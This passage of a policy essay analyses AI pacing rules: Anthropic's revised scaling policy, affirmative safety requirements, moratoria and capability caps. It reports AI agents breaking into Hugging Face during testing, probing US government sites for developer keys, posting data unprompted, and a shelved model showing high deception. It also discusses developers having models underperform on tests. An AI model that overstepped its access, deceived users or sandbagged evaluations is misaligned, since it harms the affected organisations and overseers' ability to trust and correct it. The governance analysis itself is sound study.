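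Anthropic's main justification is that a careful company that paused alone would let the least careful ones set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also described a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. Anthropic also cited the political climate and safeguards that might be impossible for a single company to achieve. It said it could have defined the higher safety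 levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's intent.

Another reason Karnofsky gives is that people at Anthropic felt enormous pressure to conclude that a model hadn't crossed one of the higher thresholds, because declaring that it had could have forced the company to pause or slow down alone. He felt this pressure himself, though he doesn't think they made unreasonable calls.

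Critics mostly object to the broken promise. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that people relied on the old commitments and that abandoning them makes future coordination harder. The old exception depended on a rival crossing a threshold first, and he sees a large difference between that and letting Anthropic go first. Yet he thinks it was better to admit the change early than to break the policy silently later. Oliver Habryka, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Habryka thinks Anthropic was right to abandon the old policy because it was unworkable, but that the company should still be accountable for the promise. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* worried that if no company tries to prove its risk is low, releasing models without proof will become standard industry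 practice.

The change was only partly a revision by the tests above. Anthropic kept much of the standard but withdrew its promise to meet it alone. The ambiguity in the biology results was new evidence about how well the thresholds worked. But Karnofsky says the poor prospects for regulation were not a recent discovery, and that he had already doubted whether anyone could protect model weights from states on a very short timeline. Anthropic both requested and approved the change. Most importantly, it still recommends the stronger measures to the whole industry, so it had not concluded they were unnecessary.

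Anthropic still showed some restraint after the commitment ended. On 30 November 2026, it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if the company paused for an extended period at significant cost. This pause does not cover internal deployment, and it is too early to say whether it will meet his conditions.

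### When a standard deserves revision

An unattainable standard can motivate people less than a merely difficult one. Karnofsky credits Anthropic's old policy with real progress on preventing users from getting help with chemical and biological weapons, a hard but achievable goal. The higher safety levels were so daunting that the urgency disappeared, and staff could either try approaches that were unlikely to work or make gradual improvements and hope the deadline was far away. He also expects a company that never cared much about a commitment to abandon it as soon as it becomes burdensome.

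Such a standard can also favour less careful developers if only the careful ones obey it. Karnofsky worries that people who find a requirement unreasonable will satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose. He also worries that Anthropic's focus on protecting model weights may have drawn effort away from many duller security improvements.

These arguments have less force against a law than against a voluntary policy. A company that binds only itself may fall behind its rivals, but a national rule binds every developer in the country, so the main concern becomes foreign competitors. Anthropic itself recommends that third parties govern all the relevant developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate. Any regulator would still face ambiguous evidence and the possibility that nobody can build the required security in time. But it can address the loss of motivation by setting achievable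 interim targets without changing the final limit.

Karnofsky doubts that a company invoking an escape clause would cause the productive public alarm many people imagine, and his doubts apply to waivers as well. In a climate like that of early 2026, he expects that nobody would do anything and that other companies would learn they could drop their commitments when they became inconvenient. A public waiver therefore needs a consequence that doesn't depend on alarm, such as a mandatory hearing or an expiry date.

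### Protecting the standard

The regulator should settle its figures before it sees the applications. Stelling and colleagues point out that an explicit risk tolerance makes any later weakening visible. It would also help to state in advance what kind of evidence would justify changing the limit, since almost any study can look relevant once a popular product is waiting for approval.

One body should set the limit and another should grant licences. Licensing officials deal with impatient applicants and see the consequences of each refusal, so they should not be able to relieve that pressure by changing the limit. Separation also makes it harder to tailor the standard to one company, though it can't prevent the favouritism that Westover fears when reviewers have to judge complicated safety cases without clear principles. However, a standard-setter removed from licensing may be slow to fix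 a bad rule. The licensing body could publish proposed corrections and require the standard-setter to give a reasoned answer by a deadline.

Both bodies should publish dissenting opinions. If two of five reviewers think the evidence is inadequate, a legislature should know that before it relies on the other three. Under its policy, Anthropic asks outside reviewers to state publicly where they disagree with its risk reports, but it guarantees a full review in only two cases. Either the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and Anthropic has significantly redacted the public version, or the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests a full review. A regulator could require reviewers to publish their disagreements in every case.

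A waiver should name the activity it covers, the estimated risk, the limit that risk exceeds and the reasons for going ahead, and it should lapse on a fixed date. Renewing it should require a new decision and new evidence. The regulator also has to calculate the total risk across renewals. If each six-month waiver carries an independent 1% chance of catastrophe, ten in a row carry a chance of about 9.6%. If the government keeps renewing waivers for the same reasons, it has in practice replaced the standard with a weaker one.

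## Refusing permission until safety is shown

A regulator that applies the affirmative safety requirement as written, without lowering its standard or granting waivers, has to refuse every developer that fails to meet it. Each refusal may look routine, but if every developer fails, the refusals together stop the industry.

### How the requirement works

Designers of American nuclear reactors must show that core damage is expected less than once in 10,000 years. Regulators often ask makers of infant cribs for evidence of safety too. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil et al., 2024) draws on both precedents to design a similar rule for AI.

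The nuclear precedent fits AI only partly. Engineers can use the failure rates of a reactor's pumps, valves and power supplies to estimate how often the reactor will fail, but nobody can do the same for a large AI model. Wasil and colleagues treat a poorly understood part of a system as a source of risk in itself, so in their view a developer can't win approval by pointing out that nobody has found a danger. They quote the physicist Richard Feynman, who wrote after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger that earlier damage to its seals had been a warning, even though it caused no catastrophe. By that reasoning, the break-in at Hugging Face counts against OpenAI's models even if it did little harm.

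Wasil and colleagues would apply the rule only to highly capable systems that pose risks to society as a whole. A regulator would have to set a threshold that a company can recognise before crossing it, such as a planned amount of training compute or a score on a capability test. A developer that expects to cross the threshold would have to apply for permission first.

The regulator also decides in advance which harms count and how much risk of each to accept. Wasil and colleagues suggest example limits of 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons and for widespread loss of control, 1 in 10,000 for misinformation, and 1 in 1,000 for an economic shock. They don't say whether these limits apply per year, per model or for all time, so a regulator could not adopt them as they stand. The limits are also very strict. One in 100,000 is 250 times lower than Greenblatt's 0.25%. To meet it, a developer starting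 from his hopeful 3% estimate for scheming would have to improve the odds by a factor of about 3,000, instead of 12 or 13.

The developer then submits its evidence, which Wasil and colleagues divide into technical and operational. The technical evidence concerns the model's behaviour, internals and training. A "sandwiching" experiment, for example, tests behaviour. A novice gives an AI feedback while it learns a task, and an expert then checks whether it learned the task or learned to produce wrong answers that the novice would believe. For evidence about internals, a regulator might present 100 models, some deceptive, and ask the developer to find the deceptive ones using only inputs on which all the models behave identically. Evidence about training would ideally include mathematical guarantees about the resulting model. The operational evidence covers security, safety culture and emergency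 plans. These plans might give the government a way to halt a dangerous experiment.

Some of this evidence did not exist when Wasil and colleagues proposed it. They acknowledged that research on model internals had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a safety case, and that few formal guarantees existed for frontier systems.

Once the regulator has the evidence, it decides whether each risk is below its limit. The developer may not go ahead until the regulator approves. Wasil and colleagues do not include deadlines or a route for appeals, but a legislature would need both, since a regulator that never answers can stop a company without giving a reason. If the regulator misses its deadline, a court could order it to decide. Automatic approval would be a bad remedy, because developers could get approved by submitting more material than the reviewers had time to read.

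Appeals could go first to a technical panel with access to the same evidence, and then to a court. The panel would ask whether the reviewers had misread an experiment, while the judges would check that the regulator had followed its own rules and treated similar companies alike. A court that found a mistake would send the application back to the regulator rather than approve the model. The refusal has to stay in force during the appeal, because a developer that loses can't recall weights that someone has already copied.

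### What stops when everyone fails

If five developers apply and the regulator refuses them all, nobody in the country may exceed the threshold, even though no legislature has voted for a halt and each refusal concerns one company's evidence. The most capable lawful models are then those that the regulator approved or exempted earlier. This de facto moratorium lasts until one developer passes.

How long it takes for any developer to demonstrate adequate safety depends on whether they all face the same obstacles. If each of five developers has a 20% chance of passing within four years, the upper end of Greenblatt's forecast, and their chances are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 67%. If they all depend on the same scientific breakthrough, it is 20%. The main obstacles are common to every developer, so the lower figure is probably closer.

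What the moratorium stops depends on which activities need permission.

| Activities that need permission | What stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Public access to new models | Training, and internal use of new models to build their successors |
| Release and internal deployment | The company's own use of new models as well | Training, and storage of finished models that someone could steal |
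| Release, internal deployment and training | The building of new models above the trigger | Research on methods, smaller models and use of existing models |

A rule that restricts only release reduces companies' revenue but lets them keep developing more capable models. The most capable models may be ones that few outsiders have examined, as with Anthropic's Model 2. If the capability gap between internal and public models widens after the refusals begin, the rule is slowing sales more than development.

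If the rule also banned all internal use, developers could never make the safety case, because they have to run a model to gather evidence about it. The regulator would need to exempt supervised testing, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. The exemption therefore has to require isolation and monitoring, and perhaps the use of government-run facilities for the riskiest tests.

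A rule that applies before training prevents a dangerous model from being built, but the developer has to argue for its safety from forecasts. Models already in use require a separate decision. In its voluntary framework, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology advises developers to stop safely when a system poses catastrophic risks, and to wait until they can manage them. Wasil and colleagues agree, and want a regulator to judge when that point has come. If no developer could show adequate safety, applying this principle could mean withdrawing models that people already depend on, which would be much harder politically than refusing new ones.

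### Whether it amounts to a ban

Critics of the affirmative safety requirement argue that it amounts to a ban. Nobody knows what a proof of safety for a frontier model would look like, so a regulator that enforced the rule literally would have to refuse everyone. A regulator unwilling to do that might instead accept thousands of pages of paperwork that only large companies could afford to produce, or a narrow test that had little to do with catastrophic risk.

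If the limit is very low, the critics are largely right about the next few years. A legislature that chooses 1 in 100,000 is probably choosing a long halt, and it should tell voters so. But the requirement doesn't have to demand strict proof. The reactor standard allows some chance of core damage, and a legislature could choose a limit for AI that developers are more likely to meet. However, few people would call even Greenblatt's more feasible 5% limit safe.

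Defenders reply that a conditional rule rewards safety work and ends when a developer meets the condition. The first company to pass can sell a model that its rivals may not, which could be worth a great deal of money. A company subject to a flat ban gains nothing by improving its safety case until the legislature lifts the ban.

That reward only works if companies think they can pass. Karnofsky saw urgency disappear at Anthropic when the required safeguards seemed out of reach, and a rule that demands a 3,000-fold improvement could have the same effect on a whole industry. Companies would also compare safety research with cheaper ways to get permission. If another year of research would raise a company's chance of passing by two percentage points, and a lobbying campaign had a 10% chance of weakening the rule, a company interested only in profit would lobby. A company that found a convincing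 method might also keep it secret so that its rivals still couldn't get permission.

If the rule is to end when a developer meets the condition, the condition has to be specific. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed common limits that developers would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached "a certain concrete milestone". *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Manheim, 2026) quotes his example, a successor to today's method of monitoring a model's chain of thought. A developer can direct research towards such a milestone far more easily than towards an instruction to satisfy the reviewers. The milestone may be unreachable, in which case the rule has the same effect as a ban, although evidence could still end it without a new law.

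### Objections from people who want a slowdown

Some of the strongest criticism comes from people who want to slow AI down more. In a November 2026 piece for the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, Westover criticised what he calls safety-case-based pacing. Under this approach, a company needs a persuasive safety argument before it deploys a model. If outside auditors reject the argument, the company stops development until it has answered their objections.

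Westover imagines a perfect audit, a "magic box" that determines whether deploying a given model in a given way would cause direct harm. Even with this box, he argues, it would be a mistake to slow development only when the box showed that a deployment would cause such harm.

One problem is that the warning may come too late. Westover compares the plan to driving towards a cliff and intending to brake near the edge, when the brakes may work more slowly than the driver expects. This is a serious objection to a rule about release, because by then the company has already built the dangerous model and may be using it. A rule about training can stop the company earlier, but it relies on forecasts, so it can still apply too late if a model is more capable than its developer predicted.

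Theft is another problem, because a company close to building a dangerous model has methods that a thief could use even if the company never deployed anything. Wasil and colleagues partly address this by making security one of the things a developer has to demonstrate. Requiring permission before training also leaves fewer dangerous models to steal. But neither measure protects a valuable algorithm at a company that hasn't applied for permission, so theft remains a problem for any refusal rule unless a separate law requires developers to secure their research.

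Westover also thinks that rivals and foreign governments will doubt a company's promise to stop once the situation becomes dangerous. Stopping now is more convincing because it requires a sacrifice, and a sudden halt later might leave too little time to negotiate an international agreement. This matters less if every developer has already failed to meet a rule on training, because the halt has already begun. But if the rule covers only release, foreign governments can see that training continues.

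His last objection to the magic box is that it gives companies an incentive to avoid a warning by keeping a model private, or by not running it on tasks where it might misbehave, such as cybersecurity tests. The public would then know less about what AI can do and might feel safer than it should. Only a release rule encourages companies to keep models private, but any refusal rule can discourage tests whose results might count against the applicant. The regulator can reduce this problem by choosing the tests itself and treating a missing result as a reason to refuse permission.

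Real audits are much worse than the magic box. Westover worries about unprincipled judgements, favouritism and official approval for dangerous work, and these problems could arise under refusal rules of any scope. He also fears that audits will fail to produce strong positive evidence of danger even when the danger is high. A series of approvals after months of refusals, with no new kind of evidence to explain them, would be a warning sign.

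In principle, weak evidence should lead to refusal, because the developer bears the burden of proof. Westover argues that people may not apply the rule that way for long. If a halt costs an industry billions of dollars a month and the reviewers can't explain exactly what would satisfy them, politicians will find it easy to blame the reviewers.

Westover's preferred alternatives have a similar weakness. He would like a competent body to decide continually how much AI research and development should go ahead, but concedes that it wouldn't be feasible to agree on this or legislate for it. As a stopgap, he suggests simpler restrictions, including a limit on the computing power companies use for AI research and a waiting period before they use new models for it. Officials could enforce these without judging a safety case, but they would still need the same immature science of risk assessment to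 decide when to relax them.

### The danger of stopping for too long

One of Westover's lesser concerns is that an excessively long halt could delay the benefits of AI and allow an adversary to build powerful AI first. This objection applies to any refusal rule, and most strongly to one that covers training. He estimates that the United States leads China by several months, while the evidence for a high-assurance case could take years to produce.

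A halt in the United States would also slow China somewhat. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) notes that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil (train their own models on) and fewer advances to steal. The American lead would therefore last longer than a simple comparison suggests, but a lead of several months is unlikely to become one of many years. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues that reducing the risk to a very low level would require many years of slowdown, and therefore probably international coordination. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, seek an agreement with China, and resume only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race.

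Others worry that development might not restart at all. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, the pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on a surge of investment that a pause would end, because investors are easily frightened. Without their money, AI would advance only through gradual improvements in computer chips. The writer considers never developing superintelligence worse than even a moderate existential risk.

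Katja Grace (2026) writes in *Live disagreements with people around me* that a very long halt is unlikely, because people probably wouldn't forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. Grace also thinks too much regulation would do far less damage than too little.

Grace is more persuasive on whether a halt would be permanent, since the chips and published research would survive and the first developer to pass would have an obvious reason to raise money. But wolajacy's warning is reasonable for a halt of uncertain length. Investors can plan around a two-year delay, but they may not keep paying for data centres while reviewers wait for a scientific discovery. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, also warns that a country could halt progress and later resume from a worse position. To avoid that, a government would have to use the halt to fund safety research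 and improve security, instead of waiting for the companies to return with better applications.

### OpenAI's pauses and its shelved model

In 2026 OpenAI several times did voluntarily what a refusal rule would compel. It halted development in July after the Hugging Face break-in became public. In August it said that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in a coming model, Astra, and slowed its work on the model (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described the evidence as preliminary. The company thus acted before it had established that the model was dangerous, as it would have to if the burden of proof were on showing safety. But the slowdown was short, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September.

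On 25 September OpenAI paused training of its latest models. Hours earlier, it had disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites over the summer. In one case, agents found developer keys for accessing Department of Education data, though they gathered only public information. In another, they took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online without being told to. OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

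Three days later the company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception. The model also went beyond what users had asked without checking with them, Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195*. The refusal therefore stopped one model but delayed the product line by only a month or two.

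These decisions show that a leading developer can tolerate a self-imposed pause, at least a brief one. They are weaker evidence about a regulator's refusal, because OpenAI set the standard, judged its own evidence and decided when to continue. Outsiders cannot check whether a developer is "confident". OpenAI's rivals could also continue during its pauses, whereas a universal refusal would stop them all.

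In a statement on 30 November, OpenAI complained about having to decide alone whether to hold back, saying that pausing training and evaluation had put it at a competitive disadvantage. A company that holds back can lose ground without knowing whether its rivals meet the same standard. OpenAI proposed successive limits on AI capability, with every developer having to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. That would be an affirmative safety requirement for development, but *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the company left open both the first threshold and how to pass the check. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Sam Altman had already discussed a coordinated voluntary pause at a staff meeting in September, though agreement with competitors looked difficult.

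A law could make all American companies halt together, so that none had to act alone, but the president opposes a halt. The day after OpenAI's September pause, Condon reported that Donald Trump had said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China. None of the bills before Congress that would let a regulator block dangerous models has become law.

Slowing AI development has broader support than refusing permission to every developer. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter in July, but according to Lifland and colleagues, it asked the government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI rather than an immediate halt. Leicht thinks policymakers will probably try to slow AI in the near future, perhaps after more incidents, and may adopt a flawed rule because nobody has prepared a better one. As of December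 2026, a regulator with the power to refuse a single release is politically conceivable. A law that stopped every American developer from training new models would probably require a different president or an incident serious enough to change the current president's mind.

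## Capping capability where inability can still be shown

If the only convincing safety argument is that a model could not do the harm in question, a legal cap on capability would allow only models for which that argument holds. Developers can already produce the evidence this requires, whereas a refusal rule may leave them waiting years for evidence that nobody knows how to produce. They could keep building and selling models below the cap without having to rule out scheming or protect the weights from foreign spies, because these models couldn't cause a catastrophe even if they schemed or were stolen.

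A cap would also give researchers time to develop the other kinds of safety argument, which Buhl and colleagues expected developers to need once models crossed dangerous thresholds.

### From an inability argument to a limit

The regulator starts by choosing the harms, and the wording matters. "Cyberattack" covers both breaking into a company's network and shutting down a national power grid, but a model that can do the first may be nowhere near able to do the second.

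Next, the regulator looks for the highest capability at which developers can still show that a model is unable to cause the chosen harm. It could take a series of existing models, from weak to strong, train each one to do its best on proxy tasks for that harm, and find the point at which the models stop clearly failing. That point may be unclear, as Anthropic found with its biology tests. Since the developer bears the burden of proof, the regulator should set the cap below the level at which results become ambiguous.

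The regulator then subtracts a margin, because a test shows only what the testers got out of the model. Clymer and colleagues point out that a red team probably won't find the best scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools or organise a long task. The team therefore has to argue that its scaffolding comes close to what attackers will find, or someone has to monitor progress in scaffolding and reassess the model. The inability also has to last for as long as the model is in use.

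Training a base model further can add a lot of capability. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compares 19 reasoning models with published weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Among models with equally good base models, scores still rose by about 6.9 points a year, compared with about 13.3 points a year overall for the best models with published weights.

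Suppose tests show inability up to a score of 140, and attackers could retrain a model for two years after its release. If Ivanov's figure applied, the regulator would subtract about 14 points and set the cap at 126, before allowing for any skills the tests had missed. The margin could be smaller if the developer keeps the weights secure and can withdraw the model.

Finally, the regulator needs something an inspector can measure. Clymer and colleagues recommend turning general guidelines into hard standards where possible, such as the aviation rule that a navigation system must locate an aircraft to within 10 nautical miles. For AI, the main candidates are training compute, scores on dangerous-capability tests, and perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

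### How a compute cap erodes

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer can estimate it before training starts, which makes it the easiest of the three to use in a rule about training. Lifland and colleagues add that a slowdown based on compute affects all frontier companies equally, so a government can't easily use it to punish a company it dislikes.

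A major weakness of a compute cap is that the same amount of compute produces a better model every year. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that developers need about six times less compute each year to reach a given capability. At that rate, a developer under a fixed cap of 10²⁶ operations could, after one year, train a model that would previously have taken about 6 × 10²⁶. To hold capability constant, the regulator would have to divide the cap by about six every year.

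| Years after adoption | What a fixed cap of 10²⁶ allows, measured in compute at the original efficiency | Cap that holds capability constant |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 6 × 10²⁶ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 2.2 × 10²⁸ | 4.6 × 10²³ |

A legislature that took two years to amend the cap would be enforcing one 36 times too loose. It could write an automatic reduction into the law, but it would have to guess the rate. If efficiency grew only threefold a year, a cap that fell sixfold a year would be four times too strict after two years. The regulator would do better to recalculate the cap at least once a year by checking how much compute the most efficient developers need to match a reference model. But as the cap fell, it would apply to many more companies and universities, and inspectors would have more training runs to find.

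*Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests a much higher rate, a sixtyfold gain per year, which would require a cap of about 1.7 × 10²⁴ after one year. A commenter objected that this result depends mainly on models such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers probably made up for inefficient methods with enormous amounts of compute. The objection matters because the most efficient developer will be the first to build a dangerous model under the cap. The sixfold figure therefore seems the better starting point.

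Even today, 10²⁶ is a generous limit. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less compute than that. Many used far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). In a year, the same cap would allow much stronger models. Outsiders had overestimated how much compute Anthropic used, so a regulator would need developers' own records to set a sensible cap.

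An average rate also hides sudden jumps. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a version with additional reasoning training and more time to think. With a little extra compute, scores rose from 48% to 77% on a set of hard science questions and from 50% to 95% on difficult mathematics problems. A regulator that had tested GPT-4o and set a compute cap just above it could have allowed a far more capable model.

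### Testing for the dangerous skill

Dangerous-capability tests come closest to measuring what the inability argument claims. If a cap limits the share of proxy tasks for building a biological weapon that a model may complete, a new training method can't make the cap obsolete, as it can with a cap on compute. However, the developer has to train a model before anyone can test it. A rule about training would therefore have to require tests at intervals during the run, and require the developer to stop if the model got too close to the limit.

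Under a capability cap, developers want low test scores, and Lifland and colleagues expect that some might make their models underperform on purpose. They think auditors could probably detect this by training the models on the tested tasks and using AI systems to search the company's research for signs of it. They also suggest keeping some tests private.

Tests that are too easy do less harm under this cap than elsewhere, because a model that passes every task is over the cap, since its developer hasn't shown inability. However, the cap may also forbid models that could pass the test but could never carry out the real attack, so developers would have a good reason to help design harder and more realistic tests.

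### OpenAI's proposed limits

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is when it predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely continuations. Developers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, called pretraining loss, and measure it on the base model, before reinforcement learning (training by reward) teaches the model to solve problems and act as an assistant.

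Jakub Pachocki favors perplexity as a measure because he thinks AI capabilities come mostly from getting better at compressing, or predicting, a very large body of text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's figures to encourage shared limits. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 measured about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 on the logarithmic scale, and that strong abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics began to appear below 0.8. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between about 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

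OpenAI's models are moving towards that range quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the figure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Getting from 0.8 to 0.7 would take about four and a half years at the old rate, but less than eight months at the new one. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape may be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI admits it tested the models on a small amount of text.

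On 30 November, OpenAI proposed safeguard checks at successive capability thresholds. In the proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, also called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". These limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. OpenAI suggested perplexity as a common measure, calling it the "closest approximation of model IQ". The proposal leaves the first limit open, and Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that it also doesn't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

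Downes is too harsh, since OpenAI did accept that a developer might have to stop and wait. But the proposal differs greatly from a cap based on inability, because OpenAI would set the first threshold by whether people can still monitor what models do, which is a control argument. Models below that threshold could still be capable of serious harm. Perplexity also compares a model with a body of text, so OpenAI would still have to explain how a score translates into a limit "relative to people".

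### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan answered for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He called loss an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own curve, but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss.

The most important limitation of loss as a measure of capability is that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning. Faisal reports that on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index, OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 score 127, 142.5 and 149, yet their losses are almost identical, between 0.902 and 0.904. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.876, but scores only 137. A cap based on loss would therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss indicates the least it can probably do, but not the most. An inability argument has to show an upper limit on what a model can do, so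 loss alone can't support an inability cap.

Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's figures similarly. Pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Apart from GPT-4.5's larger size, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later stages of training, so a limit on perplexity would hardly have slowed the company during those years.

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could easily make the figure look worse without weakening the model, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity however capable it is. Manheim agrees that deliberate sabotage would be fairly easy, but thinks perplexity is still harder to game than most plausible measures. Auditors could look for sabotage in the training records, so the problem seems manageable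 if they have enough access.

The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the practice settings in which its models earn rewards, and 凤凰网科技 reports that the company has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Companies have little interest in admitting this, which makes the worry more credible. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also notes Kaplan's point that companies could use the delay to find better ways to train models.

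Ivanov's study suggests that a perplexity cap could at most halve the speed of progress, if his results for models with published weights also hold for the leading companies' models, which he stresses is far from certain. That might be enough for someone who wants to slow AI down, but it isn't enough for an inability cap, because models would still cross the dangerous threshold later.

Besides loss, Kaplan would track a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Capability after training is the most useful for a cap based on inability, although a general index can't show whether a model has a particular dangerous skill. A regulator could use planned compute to decide which training runs to inspect and dangerous-capability tests to decide which models to allow. A sharp fall in perplexity could prompt new tests.

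### When existing models are already over the cap

Developers can no longer argue that their best models are incapable of some cyberattacks, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have broken into real organisations' systems. They may still be able to argue that their models can't attack a whole country's infrastructure, but OpenAI could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. A legislature that wanted to cap cyber capability at a level where inability can still be shown might have to set the cap below the level of models that people use every day.

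The government could freeze capability at today's level, which would stop the danger from growing much while leaving users with what they have. A freeze would also give defenders time. Leicht worries that they will still be dealing with the effects of Anthropic's Mythos when an open-source equivalent appears. If companies fixed the weaknesses that current models can exploit, a frozen model would gradually become less dangerous, provided that better scaffolding and later training didn't offset this. But a freeze would permit models that fail the inability test, so the government should record it as a waiver, with an estimated risk and an expiry date.

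The government would also have to decide which company's models set the level for the freeze. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's figures include three internal models, from August, September and November 2026, and that the November model is significantly more capable than Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. If the government froze capability at the level of the best public model, Anthropic would already be over the limit. If it used the best internal model instead, every other company could build up to a level that the public has never seen.

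Withdrawing the models is more consistent with a cap, but much more disruptive. Businesses would lose tools they rely on, and defenders would lose systems that help them find weaknesses before attackers do. Nobody could withdraw weights that had already been published or stolen. Withdrawal makes most sense for a model that few people use yet, or one whose developer has lost control of it.

A legislature could instead set a separate cap for each harm. It might keep the biology cap at a level where developers can still show inability, but accept monitoring and restrictions in place of proof of inability for cyberattacks. General models tend to improve at many things at once, so a cyber cap kept at the inability level would probably hold back the whole model, even if the model was harmless in biology. Separate caps therefore help only if the government admits that some of them no longer rest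 on inability and demands a proper control argument for those.

The cap could also apply to a use instead of a model. Lifland and colleagues suggest barring companies from using models for AI research if they score above a certain level on the capability index, or, more simply, imposing a waiting period of about nine months. Lifland and Dean (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, call the score-based version a freeze and rate a limit on research compute as similarly good or slightly better. A freeze would address the danger of AI systems building their successors, but it would not stop a customer from getting help with a cyberattack.

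A temporary freeze recorded as a waiver looks like the least bad choice for cyberattack, with separate inability caps for the harms where developers can still meet them. This arrangement would at least prevent the loss of the inability argument for cyberattack from becoming a reason to abandon it for other harms.

### Signs that a cap is failing

The clearest sign that the cap was failing would be rising scores on new, private tests while every company stayed within the official limit. Another would be a group of models just below the cap that performed much better for users than for inspectors. An incident caused by a permitted model would be even stronger evidence, and the regulator should then lower the cap for that harm until it understands what its tests missed.

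A cap can also fail without any visible change in the models. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Manheim's post, objects that companies would keep making algorithmic progress under a limit on trained models, and that China might eventually steal it. If the cap then ended, developers could apply several years of improvements in a single training run. A limit on research compute would reduce this problem, but companies might break it by using unmonitored computers. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, considers this a weakness of almost every limit on the inputs to AI research.

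### Open weights and frozen rankings

In principle, an inability cap suits models with published weights better than any other safety rule, because an inability argument doesn't rely on anyone restricting the model. A developer could publish the weights of a model below the cap without policing its users, as long as the safety margin allowed for later retraining. But a national cap can't stop a foreign developer from publishing a stronger model. If one did, the cap would do much less to prevent misuse, though it would still reduce the danger from misaligned models inside the country's own companies.

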